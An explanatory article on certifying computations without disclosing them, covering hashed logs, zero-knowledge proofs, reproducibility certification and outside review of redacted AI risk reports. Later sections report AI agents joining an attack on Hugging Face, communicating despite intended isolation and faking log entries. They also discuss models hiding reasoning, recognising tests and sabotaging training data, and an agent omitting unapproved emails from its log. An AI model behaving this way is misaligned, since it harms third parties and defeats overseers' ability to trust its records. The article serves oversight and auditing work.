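# Redacted audit trails for AI systems: certifying a computation without disclosing its internal state

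## What it means to certify a computation without showing it

A redacted audit trail is a record of a computation, parts of which the owner withholds, together with evidence that lets an outsider check stated properties of the whole. The term is descriptive and doesn't refer to an established standard. The computation may be a developer's test of an AI model, the training of that model, a single reply to a user, or a month's work by an AI agent (a model that acts through other software, for instance by sending email). The evidence, called the certificate, can be a human reviewer's signed verdict, a processor's signed statement about the code it has loaded, or a cryptographic proof.

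Certificates are needed because auditors want the full record, since any omitted part may be the one that matters, while owners often have good reasons to withhold some of it. In clinical trials, medical imaging and financial compliance, according to *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025), regulators expect every critical operation to leave a trail they can inspect months or years later, while operators must protect health records, model internals and proprietary algorithms. Some records are also dangerous to disclose, because a log of tests that check whether an AI system will help with biological weapons may contain the instructions the testers were looking for.

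In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) consider a rightsholder who suspects that a developer trained a model on copyrighted work, and they describe the older ways to check. The developer can release the data, the random seed and the final weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model) so that anyone can replay the training, which is convincing but keeps none of this secret. Or the two sides can agree on a third party who sees everything. That party needs rare expertise and security good enough to protect somebody else's trade secrets, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues argue that in many cases no candidate exists whom both sides trust.

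### Provers, commitments and attestations

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an insurance company that approves or denies claims with a secret model. An auditor wants to know whether the model is accurate on a dataset the auditor chooses. The company is the prover, which makes a claim about a computation, and the auditor is the verifier, which checks that claim. The statement is the public claim, such as "the model behind this published value decides at least 95% of these cases correctly". The witness is the secret data that makes the statement true, which here is the model's weights.

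The "published value" in that statement is a commitment, a short value that fixes secret data without revealing it. Provers usually build one from a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string (32 bytes for SHA-256) so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. The prover takes the data m and a fresh random string ρ, computes com = Commit(m; ρ) and publishes com. A commitment has to be hiding, so that com reveals nothing about m, and binding, so that the prover cannot later open the same com as some different m′. Without binding, the insurer could pass the audit with one model and then decide its customers' claims with another.

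Another way to certify a computation is to run it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter its contents. When the environment loads a program, the hardware takes a hash of the code and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's maker, producing a signed statement called an attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists what an outsider can then check about an AI system that scores grant applications. The checks include whether the signature leads back to the manufacturer, whether the hash matches a reference list naming the approved model, rubric and prompt, and whether anybody changed the output afterwards.

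### A log of eight entries

Suppose an agent takes eight actions in a day and its operator logs each one on its own line, with the time and a flag that is 1 if the action broke company policy and 0 if it did not. The operator wants to commit to the whole log tonight and still be able to reveal single lines next month. It can do this with a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose single root commits to many entries, any of which the operator can reveal alone.

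The operator hashes each entry to get h1 to h8, then hashes neighbours together in pairs until one value remains:

```
                       root
                 /              \
           h1234                  h5678
          /     \                /     \
       h12       h34          h56       h78
      /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
     h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

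*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies such a tree for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. It adds a 0 byte to the front of each entry and a 1 byte to the front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off an inner node of the tree as an entry. The operator publishes only the root that evening.

A month later an auditor asks about entry 3. The operator sends the entry and three sibling hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. Writing H for the hash function and ‖ for "followed by", the auditor computes:

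1. h3 = H(0 ‖ entry 3)
2. h34 = H(1 ‖ h3 ‖ h4)
3. h1234 = H(1 ‖ h12 ‖ h34)
4. root = H(1 ‖ h1234 ‖ h5678)

If the last value equals the published root, entry 3 was the third entry in the log the operator committed to. To change the entry afterward and still match the root, the operator would need to find a second input with the same hash somewhere along that path. The evidence stays small as the log grows, because each doubling of the log adds only one sibling hash. For a million entries, the auditor needs twenty sibling hashes, or 640 bytes.

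The scheme described so far can leak hidden entries. The auditor holds h4, the plain hash of an entry that was meant to stay hidden. If the auditor can guess the time and action in that entry, only the flag is uncertain, and hashing both versions reveals it. If the auditor can also guess the times and actions in the other hidden entries, h12 takes at most four trials and h5678 at most sixteen, so at most 22 trials recover all seven hidden flags. To prevent this, the operator adds a different random string, called a salt, to each entry before hashing it, so that the first step becomes h3 = H(0 ‖ salt 3 ‖ entry 3). The operator gives the auditor salt 3 with entry 3 and keeps the other seven salts secret. With salts of 128 random bits, guessing is infeasible.

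Cryptographers met the same problem in signed documents. An ordinary digital signature becomes invalid if any character changes, so the holder of a signed witness statement cannot black out an address and still show that the rest is genuine. In 2002, Johnson, Molnar, Song and Wagner coined the term "redactable signature" for a signature that lets the holder delete parts of a document and derive a valid signature for what remains, without the signer's secret key. Samelin (2012) notes that Steinfeld and Bull introduced the same concept that year as "Content Extraction Signatures". The scheme of Johnson and colleagues combines a Merkle tree with a second tree that generates random salts from seeds, so the holder can pass on a few seeds instead of a long list of salts.

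The length of a deleted passage can be enough to reveal what it said, for example whether it read "Approved" or "Not Approved". Chang, Lim and Xu (2009), in *Short Redactable Signatures for Strings using Random Trees*, pointed out that existing schemes disclosed this length, and they built one that hides it. Some schemes also prevent the recipient from telling whether anything is missing. *Redactable Signatures for Tree-Structured Data* calls this transparency and distinguishes it from privacy, which means that nobody can recover the deleted data. Transparency in this sense would be a defect in an audit trail, because the auditor ought to see that seven lines out of eight are blank.

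Operators of AI agents have begun to use these techniques. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), each row of an agent's log contains the hash of the row before it, forming a hash chain. The row hashes cover digests of the content and the decisions taken, but not the encrypted payloads, so the operator can delete old payloads and the chain still verifies. A privileged insider can still rewrite the entire log, and only a copy of the latest hash held by someone else would expose the change. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log keeper can also show different readers different versions of the log. These risks make where the owner publishes the root as important as how they compute it.

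### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

An auditor who has checked entry 3 knows nothing about the other seven flags. The operator may also have picked entry 3 because it looked good. Showing only some entries is called selective disclosure, which is legitimate for privacy but misleading if the operator leaves out the unfavourable ones. The auditor would like to learn a fact about all eight entries without seeing them.

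A zero-knowledge proof can certify a computation by proving that a statement about it is true while revealing nothing else about the witness. Such a proof has three defining properties. Completeness means an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier. Soundness means a prover can get a false statement accepted only with negligible or stated probability. Many systems offer the stronger "knowledge soundness", under which a prover who convinces the verifier must have a valid witness. Zero knowledge means the verifier could have produced the same kind of transcript without the witness, and so learns nothing from it except that the statement is true.

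That sounds impossible until one sees a small case. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, gives Schnorr's identification protocol as the standard example, and toy numbers are enough to run it. Count modulo 23, so that only the remainder after division by 23 matters; the powers of 2 then repeat every 11 steps. The prover knows a secret exponent x = 7, and the public value is y = 2^7 = 13. The exchange has three moves:

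1. The prover picks a random number w, say 5, and sends a = 2^5 = 9.
2. The verifier sends back a random challenge, say e = 3.
3. The prover answers with z = w + e·x = 26, which is 4 modulo 11.

The verifier checks that 2^z equals a·y^e. Here 2^4 is 16, and 9 × 13^3 also leaves a remainder of 16. Anyone who can answer two different challenges for the same a can calculate x from the answers, so a cheat who does not know x can prepare for at most one challenge in eleven. The verifier gets nothing from the conversation that it could not have produced alone, because a person without x can choose e and z first and then work out an a that fits. Anyone can find x by trial with numbers this small, but real systems use numbers large enough to prevent this and make the cheat's chance of success negligible. They also commonly replace the verifier's challenge with a hash of the conversation so far (the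 Fiat–Shamir transform), which turns the exchange into a single file that anyone can check later.

Proofs about whole computations need more complex methods. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, describe the usual form, in which the prover expresses the computation as a circuit C of arithmetic operations, with a public input x and a witness w, and proves knowledge of some w for which C(x, w) = 0. For the log, x is the published root and w is the eight entries with their eight salts. The circuit recomputes all fifteen hashes in the tree, compares the result with the root, and checks that every flag is 0. If the proof verifies, none of the eight entries carries a violation flag, and the auditor has confirmed this without reading any of them. With a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), the prover doesn't have to build such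 circuits by hand. This software proves that an ordinary program ran correctly on secret input and gave a stated public output.

*Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (2025) proposes something similar for messages between agents. After a session ends, an agent sends an auditing service counts and hashes from that session, with a proof that they are correct.

However, the proof about the log concerns only the flags and doesn't establish that they were set correctly. If the operator's software marks a harmful action with a 0, the proof is still valid.

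### Authentic is not the same as complete

Everything above concerns the log the operator committed to. Whether that log contains everything the agent did is a separate question, and auditors have long treated it as one. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, takes the distinction from the auditing standard ISA 315, which separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event was recorded).

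Zhao's hypothetical teaching case concerns a firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which keeps its own log, shows four. The gateway's log reveals the discrepancy but doesn't establish whether the agent sent the fourth email by an unlogged path, the agent's log lost an entry, or a person used the same account.

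A log alone cannot certify that every email had approval if the agent can leave entries out. Suppose that in one case an agent sends two emails in a month, both with approval, and in another it sends the same two plus a third without approval, which it omits from its log. The log is identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict, even though the claim is true in the first case and false in the second. Signatures don't help, because the agent signs the same entries either way, and neither would a zero-knowledge proof over the log, because its witness is also the same. Such a claim is much easier to contradict than to support. One authenticated email with no matching entry in a complete register of approvals is enough to contradict it, while supporting it requires evidence that would have revealed any violation.

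Zhao also reports an experiment from a 2026 preprint by Dai and colleagues, who injected 28 omissions and fabrications into agent records. A hash chain over the agent software's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The sample is small, but given the argument from the two histories, we would expect the hash chain to miss at least the omissions.

The practical answer is a second record that the audited party does not write. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes placing independent recording components at five points an agent must pass through to act: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages to other agents, writes to memory, and delegation of tasks. Each component numbers its entries in order, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering. This works only for channels that pass through such a component. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which applies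 from December 2027, requires that high-risk systems allow the automatic recording of events, but Zhao observes that it does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

### Five questions for any certificate

Certificates from reviewers, chips and mathematics look very different, and the same five questions make them comparable.

1. What exactly is the statement? "Our agent is safe" is beyond checking, because it names no policy, no period and no records. Zhao asks claimants to fix all of these, with the rule for deciding, before anyone reads the evidence. Scope matters just as much for models: as Luck and colleagues stress, a proof of accuracy on one audit dataset does not by itself cover the data that the model meets after deployment.

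2. What ties the statement to the real system? A proof binds a claim to a committed value, and the prover chose that value. Gopalakrishna discusses a trading agent that proves a client's order is under a limit without revealing the amount. If the agent committed to the wrong amount, the proof still verifies. Something else has to connect the commitment to the source, such as a signature from the database that holds the order.

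3. Whom or what must the reader trust? With a reviewer it is a person's competence and independence, and with an attestation it is the chip's maker and the platform. A cryptographic proof rests on mathematical assumptions and on the correctness of the software, and sometimes on a setup ceremony as well. One version of the system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues relies on public parameters that more than 75 parties generated together, and it is secure provided that at least one of them was honest.

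4. What leaks? The salted tree hides every line, yet the auditor may still learn that there were eight. The system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues hides a model's weights and reveals its architecture. The answer is itself information, too, and an auditor who may ask many questions about one secret can piece together a good deal of it.

5. What does it cost, and who pays? Peng and colleagues rate the running overhead of trusted hardware as low and that of zero-knowledge proofs as moderate to high. Most of the burden falls on the prover. For a simple check that a 32-bit number lies under a limit, Gopalakrishna measured 6.2 milliseconds to prove, 1.0 to verify, and a proof of 608 bytes. The cost climbs steeply with the computation: in 2024 Waiwitlikhit and colleagues needed at least 47.5 seconds to prove a training step on a single image for a small image classifier, and about 10 milliseconds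 to check the result.

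## Reproducibility certificates for research on confidential data

The simplest way to certify a computation without publishing it is to let one trusted party see everything and announce only a verdict. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues doubted that AI developers and their critics could often agree on such a party. Economists who work with French government records have had one since 2019, when Christophe Hurlin of the University of Orléans and Christophe Pérignon of the business school HEC Paris founded cascad, the Certification Agency for Scientific Code and Data. The agency is a non-profit laboratory funded by the French National Centre for Scientific Research and several universities and research institutions.

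Many government records on people's taxes, income, employment or health are open only to accredited users inside a secure computing environment. An economist with access can publish tables drawn from those records, but the journal's referees cannot open the records to check the tables. *Certify reproducibility with confidential data* (Pérignon, Gadouche and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) proposes that a third party also get access, rerun the analysis and certify the result.

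The certificate concerns reproducibility in a narrow sense, which Colliard, Hurlin and Pérignon (2022), in *The Economics of Research Reproducibility*, summarise as "same data + same code = same results". Replicability is a separate property, which Vilhuber (2023), in *Reproducibility and Transparency versus Privacy and Confidentiality*, following the US National Academies, defines as consistent results across different studies of the same scientific question. In the terms introduced earlier, cascad certifies the statement "this code, run on these records, produces the tables in this paper", and the confidential records are the witness.

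### How cascad checks a paper

The researcher first prepares a package, which under cascad's *Guidelines for authors* (2019) should contain the draft manuscript, the code behind every table and figure, the data (or directions for accessing them) and a README file. The README has to name each dataset and its creator, list the software with version numbers, estimate the memory and running time, and give the order in which to run the programs.

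Confidential records stay at the Centre d'accès sécurisé aux données (CASD) and are not included in this package. CASD is a public data centre that holds data from 378 sources and serves 742 institutions, according to *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility* (Pérignon, 2024). According to CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* page, a cascad employee accredited by the French committee on statistical confidentiality receives access to a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that holds the researcher's code and the data it needs. The access ends with the certification. CASD identifies the data by source, product and version so that the certifier works on the same raw records as the researcher did.

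The certifier recreates the researcher's computing environment, with the same operating system, software versions and libraries, and tries to run the code from start to finish. The certifier then checks every number in the original tables against the regenerated one, and compares the level, shape and position of the curves and points in the figures. Pérignon reports that, apart from getting access to restricted data, rebuilding the environment takes the most time. Finding the results can also be slow, because a lot of research code leaves its numbers in a long log file instead of producing finished tables.

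The next step depends on who asked for the check. A researcher who applied directly receives the certificate and can attach it to a journal submission. The code and the article go into Zenodo, a public repository, unless the researcher objects. If a journal asked, cascad sends a report to the journal's data editor, who decides whether the paper passes or needs another round. Pérignon thinks it crucial that the editor makes the final decision, since an outside certifier may not know the field's standards.

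### Inside a certificate

*Research Reproducibility with Confidential Data*, by Gadouche, Hurlin and colleagues, describes the founders' early plan. A referee who specialises in the software and an editor who knows the scientific field would together award a rating, the highest being RRR.

One such rating is public, in cascad's *Reproducibility Certificate* (2021) for "Non-Standard Errors", a working paper by Albert Menkveld and many co-authors on how far results differ when separate teams test the same hypotheses on the same data. The first page gives the title, nine authors, the date and the rating, RRR ("Perfectly reproducible"). The second page has room for major and minor concerns, and the certifier listed none. A 32-page execution report then records the processor, memory, operating system and Python version, and prints the original and regenerated versions of 18 tables and five figures,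 one after the other.

The certifier of that paper could download all the files from a repository. Readers can check less when the data are held inside CASD, as they were for "Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation" by Johan Hombert and Adrien Matray, which CASD lists as certified in its environment. Under CASD's default terms, they can read the code but can't run it on the records. Without the certificate, nobody outside CASD could tell whether the published program produced the published tables.

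### How often results reproduce

*Computational Reproducibility in Finance* (Pérignon, Akmansoy and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of this kind in finance. In the #fincap project, 168 research teams answered the same six questions from the same 720 million financial transactions, producing more than 1,000 answers, each with its code. When cascad reran the code, it got exactly the same result only 52% of the time.

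Reproducibility was higher for teams that had better coding skills or put in more effort, and lower for complex code and more technical questions. Seniority and peer reviewers' ratings made no apparent difference. Pérignon, Akmansoy and colleagues also found that researchers were strongly overconfident about the reproducibility of their own work. Readers therefore can't put much weight on a team's standing or assurances, which is a good reason to have someone rerun the code.

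Other samples have higher reproducibility rates. Menkveld (2023) reports that cascad's verifiers fail to reproduce about one third of the papers they check for economics journals. *Computational Reproducibility and Robustness of Empirical Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur, Ankel-Peters and colleagues, 2026) tested 110 recent articles from leading journals and reproduced over 85% of the published claims. All of those journals require authors to share data and code. That probably explains part of the gap, since Pérignon attributes most failures to missing materials and bugs. An exact match is also a demanding standard, so the three rates don't form a trend.

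None of these figures is a pass rate for certificates issued inside CASD. The service has grown. Pérignon put its work for the journals of two economics associations at around 80 papers in 2024, and Pérignon's CV lists more than 600 studies verified for all clients as of June 2026.

### A reproducible result can still be false

Suppose a dataset holds the incomes of ten people. Nine earn 30,000 euros each, and the tenth income is missing, which the statistical office marks with the number 999,999. A researcher forgets to remove that marker and reports an average income of 127,000 euros. The certifier runs the same program on the same records and gets the same average, so the paper receives its RRR even though the average is about four times too high.

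cascad's co-founder is open about this limit. In an earlier version of his article on third-party verification, Pérignon (2023) listed things that a certifier does not check: whether the claims and equations in the paper correspond to the code, whether the code contains typos, and whether the authors manipulated or fabricated data.

CASD makes fabrication harder because the certifier takes the raw records from the data centre, which got them from a ministry or a statistical office, so a researcher can't invent them. This is a stronger link to the real world than a commitment the prover chose alone, but it depends on the data holder. *Increasing Trust in Research with Third-Party Reproducibility Certification* describes a study of chloroquine and COVID-19 that *The Lancet* published in May 2020. The authors retracted it two weeks later, after the company Surgisphere declined to transfer the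 full dataset to independent reviewers. A certifier would have had no data to rerun the analysis on. If a data holder handed over invented records, the rerun would still match the original results.

An analysis can also be fragile without containing a mistake. A researcher may try forty ways of analysing the records and submit only the code for the one that gives a striking result. Rerunning that code will not expose this form of selective disclosure. Brodeur and colleagues also changed the analyses in their sample to see whether the results held up. Only 72% of the statistically significant estimates did, compared with the 85% of claims that reproduced.

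How much should a certificate raise a reader's confidence, then? Colliard and colleagues offer a simple model that helps. A paper is correct with probability π. Correct papers always pass the reproducibility check, and the check catches a wrong paper with probability p. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a paper which passed is correct is

π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − p)).

As an invented example, suppose half of all papers are correct. If the check catches one wrong paper in five, a pass raises the probability that a paper is correct from 50% to about 56%. If it catches four in five, the probability rises to about 83%. The size of the increase depends on p, the share of wrong papers the check catches. The reproduction rates above don't measure p, because they count failed reruns rather than false findings, and p is zero for errors like the missing income.

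Colliard and colleagues argue that requiring authors to disclose their data and code would also raise π itself, because it gives them a reason to look harder for errors beforehand. Pérignon has seen something like this at cascad, where authors often discover typos and mistakes while assembling the package. Publishing the code helps too, since other economists can read it and may notice that it doesn't handle the value 999,999.

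### Who checks the certifier

When HEC Paris announced the *Launch of the world's first public laboratory dedicated to certifying the reproducibility of scientific research* in 2019, the founders of the laboratory, cascad, expected trust to be their biggest challenge. Data producers had to trust cascad before they would give it access, and a certificate was not worth having unless journals trusted cascad too.

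Researchers pay for their own certification, which gives the certifier some incentive to be lenient. Certification was free during the pilot with CASD, but a researcher now pays cascad €500, and CASD charges a further €2,000 for the secure environment after a project's first certification. The researcher also controls what the public learns, because under the 2019 guidelines cascad publishes a certificate only if the author agrees and the results reproduce accurately enough. A missing certificate could therefore mean that the code failed or that nobody applied. Journals avoid this problem because their data editors receive the report whatever it contains.

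"Non-Standard Errors" has a certificate from cascad, whose head, Pérignon, lists the paper among his own publications. His CV notes that he designed and implemented the project's verification policy. The certificate names nine authors and he isn't one of them, though the execution report adds "et al." to the list. There is no sign that the rerun went wrong, and the paired tables let anyone compare the numbers, but a certifier with no connection to the paper would have been more convincing. Much of the research on reproducibility rates and the price of verification also comes from cascad's founders, as Hurlin and Pérignon disclose in their paper with Colliard. The certifier promises only best efforts, so it owes no damages if a certificate is mistaken.

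Most of the cost is labour and access. Colliard and colleagues estimate that the average check takes 10 hours of work and that access to a new dataset costs about €5,000 on average. Sharing one certifier saves money because several papers can use the same data. Pérignon cites a later estimate that using a single team instead of separate ones would cut the average cost for 12 leading economics journals from $763 to $330 a paper. He also notes that 134 articles based on CASD data appeared in 91 different journals. Without a shared certifier, each journal would need its own lengthy accreditation. If they all relied on a single team, however, they would share its blind spots.

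A second certifier could, in principle, repeat the check. *Increasing Trust in Research with Third-Party Reproducibility Certification* explains that the partners seal and archive the environment after each certification, including the data, documentation and code. Another accredited person could reopen it and run everything again, with far less work on the software than the first certifier had. But that person would need the same permissions, and ordinary readers would have to take a second verdict on trust. Readers must place similar trust in the reviewers of AI companies' unredacted risk reports, although those reviewers judge arguments rather than just compare numbers. A cryptographic proof, such as Google's for an unpublished quantum circuit, removes the need for a trusted reviewer.

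*Reproducibility With Confidential Data* (2023) describes how Portugal's central bank makes rerunning the code part of the research process. Outside researchers write their scripts on the bank's servers using deliberately altered data, whose results are useless for publication. They then ask the bank's staff to run the scripts on the real records. Someone other than the author has therefore run the code before there is a valid result to publish, but that person works for the institution that holds the data.

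## Redacted risk reports and reviewers who see the full text

A developer has to argue that its AI model is unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, because nobody can check this claim by rerunning a program and comparing the results with published numbers, as a cascad certifier does. The argument relies on test results, details of how the developer trained the model and observations of the model at work, and the developer wants to keep some of this evidence secret. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes such arguments as risk reports with some passages removed. It shows the complete text to an outside reviewer, whose published opinion serves as the certificate. In 2025 and 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, reviewed several of these reports.

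### The pilot sabotage report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) asked whether Anthropic's deployed models might act against people's wishes in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. They wrote the report as practice for duties the company might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules for managing catastrophic risks.

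METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) summarises the report's argument, which covers nine routes to harm, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Three general claims about Claude Opus 4 support the argument: it is unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same across conversations.

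METR began its official review in August 2025. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, an internal review by another Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's capability thresholds. METR also listed the assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. One item on this "assurance checklist" was that Anthropic had shared with METR everything it knew that was essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities. METR published the questions without Anthropic's answers, which it could not make public.

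METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Claude models can write out their reasoning before they respond, and reading that text is one way to notice bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing such intentions down, the model may learn to leave them out while still acting on them. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. A reviewer who only read the full text would probably have missed this.

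To check the answers against what employees knew, METR asked Anthropic to let staff read the completed checklist, so that they could notice false answers, and to let METR interview people who had not yet seen it. Anthropic called for volunteers and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication METR had interviewed one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. One interview is weak evidence, because if one relevant employee in ten knew that an answer was false, METR would have a 90% chance of missing it by interviewing one employee at random. With ten interviews, the chance would still be about 35% (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

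### What the public version left out

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions as well as the argument. The redactions were relatively small and removed technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ across generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed that the marks were accurate. Without that confirmation, a reader might suspect that Anthropic had also rewritten the surrounding sentences.

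Anthropic said it removed some material because it could help people misuse AI, and some because it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) repeats both reasons and gives information about computing resources and training as examples of commercially sensitive material. METR agreed that one of these reasons applied to everything Anthropic had removed, and that the details would plausibly have helped competitors. It judged that publishing them would have done little for safety or transparency, or even been harmful.

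Only someone who has read the original risk report can tell whether a redaction hides something decisive or something harmless. For example, a hypothetical redacted report might contain the sentence "Our monitoring covers ___ of the model's internal use." Other readers can't tell whether the missing figure is 99% or 9%.

METR named two redactions in the pilot report as material to its assessment. The first removed an estimate of the increase in "effective compute" behind Opus 4. Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic used the estimate to help rule out a dramatic jump in ability over an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The second removed details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR needed those details to judge whether the report's conclusion also applied to Opus 4.1.

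At METR's suggestion, the public report now mentions that Anthropic shared this information with its reviewer. METR thought it was right to withhold the figures themselves, but it could not directly verify the compute estimates and had to trust Anthropic. Readers in turn have to trust METR on this point, where the redactions matter most.

### Where METR disagreed

METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues with the report, and the final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Anthropic fixed many of the problems between drafts, though some of the issues in the final review were new.

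METR's first significant concern was that a model might act on bad goals almost automatically, without writing any reasoning about them, especially if training had discouraged it from writing such reasoning. METR also thought that Opus 4 might recognise a test without reasoning about it, which would make its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Finally, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning training data. METR pointed out that even current systems might conceivably manage this if a company took no precautions.

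None of these issues changed METR's overall view, largely because of its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. Those reasons will become less reassuring as models improve, because a more capable model could do more damage if it had motives the tests missed. Readers can judge most of these objections for themselves, since they concern arguments that remain in the public version.

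Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic could inspect the review before METR published it. The two organizations informally understood that Anthropic would look for confidential information and would not need to approve METR's conclusions. METR reports that Anthropic made no changes.

### Later reports and changing drafts

The practice continued in 2026, when Anthropic adopted a version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that relies on regular Risk Reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the 11 February version of a report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR also reviewed another version it received on 3 March. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text both times.

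In May, METR (2026) published two reviews of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 and less capable models pose very little catastrophic risk by automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also draws on evidence from METR's previous review. That evidence included five passages the public could not read, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

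These reviews came in pairs because Anthropic was still revising the text. When METR published the May reviews, it expected the updated Risk Report to contain the changes it had seen, though possibly worded differently. It promised another review if any differences affected its opinion. METR recommends that readers use the original review, which covers the report as METR first received it.

A review of one draft is weak evidence about another. With almost no effort, Anthropic could commit to the full text by publishing its SHA-256 hash, and METR could quote the same hash in its review to identify the version it read. The hash would need a salt, as in the eight-entry log, so that nobody could recover a short redaction by guessing.

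METR used looser terms for a pilot exercise with several AI companies. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a company could leave silently at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR noted this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR concedes that this judgement was subjective and that companies removed a number of interesting supporting details. Silent exits allow selective disclosure on a larger scale, because readers learn only about the companies that chose to stay.

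### Investigating OpenAI's agents

Reviewers can also examine the record of an incident. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour, and they spent six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack.

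The investigators worked mainly from a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. After the investigators questioned how it had assembled the data and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a broader set of transcripts.

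METR estimates that the final set captures a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. The investigators could compare the transcripts with the messages, like the mail gateway's log in Zhao's example of the missing email, but OpenAI supplied both records. They saw one transcript from before 6 July and relied on OpenAI's word that the rest contained no critical steps. OpenAI also told them that the transcripts were unredacted, and they noticed no sign of redaction.

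Even an honest developer that hands over everything may give reviewers a false record, because its agents may have faked some of the entries. METR estimates that agents deliberately faked entries in over 7% of the transcripts. The cases it found were small and easy to spot. It found no case in which an agent had successfully altered a log afterwards, but it could not rule this out.

The three investigators couldn't read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its analysis agents had misled it.

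OpenAI set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for fuller investigations that would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training, and that METR acknowledges these investigations could take weeks or months.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published account, apart from a high-level description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

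According to a statement at the top of the public version, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. This helps a good deal, but readers with other questions may care about redactions that didn't affect those conclusions. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions.

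### Redaction rules in California and Illinois

Everything described so far was voluntary, but the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to publish a report with each new model. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish their framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments.

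Developers may redact information when necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. In the published version, they must describe the character and justification of each redaction "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". They must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

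These grounds cover most of what a developer could reasonably want to hide, but some secrets belong to other companies. Martinez, writing about the law for a legal journal's website, points out that developers often license information under non-disclosure agreements and must reconcile those contracts with their new duties. The clause mentions the developer's own trade secrets, but it is less clear whether it also covers a supplier's.

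The clause doesn't require anyone outside the company to check that a redaction was necessary, and a developer can keep its explanation vague if a precise one would reveal the secret. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties. The retained text would be useful evidence in such a case. But developers don't have to publish a cryptographic commitment to it, so an official who reads it four years later has to trust that nobody has changed it.

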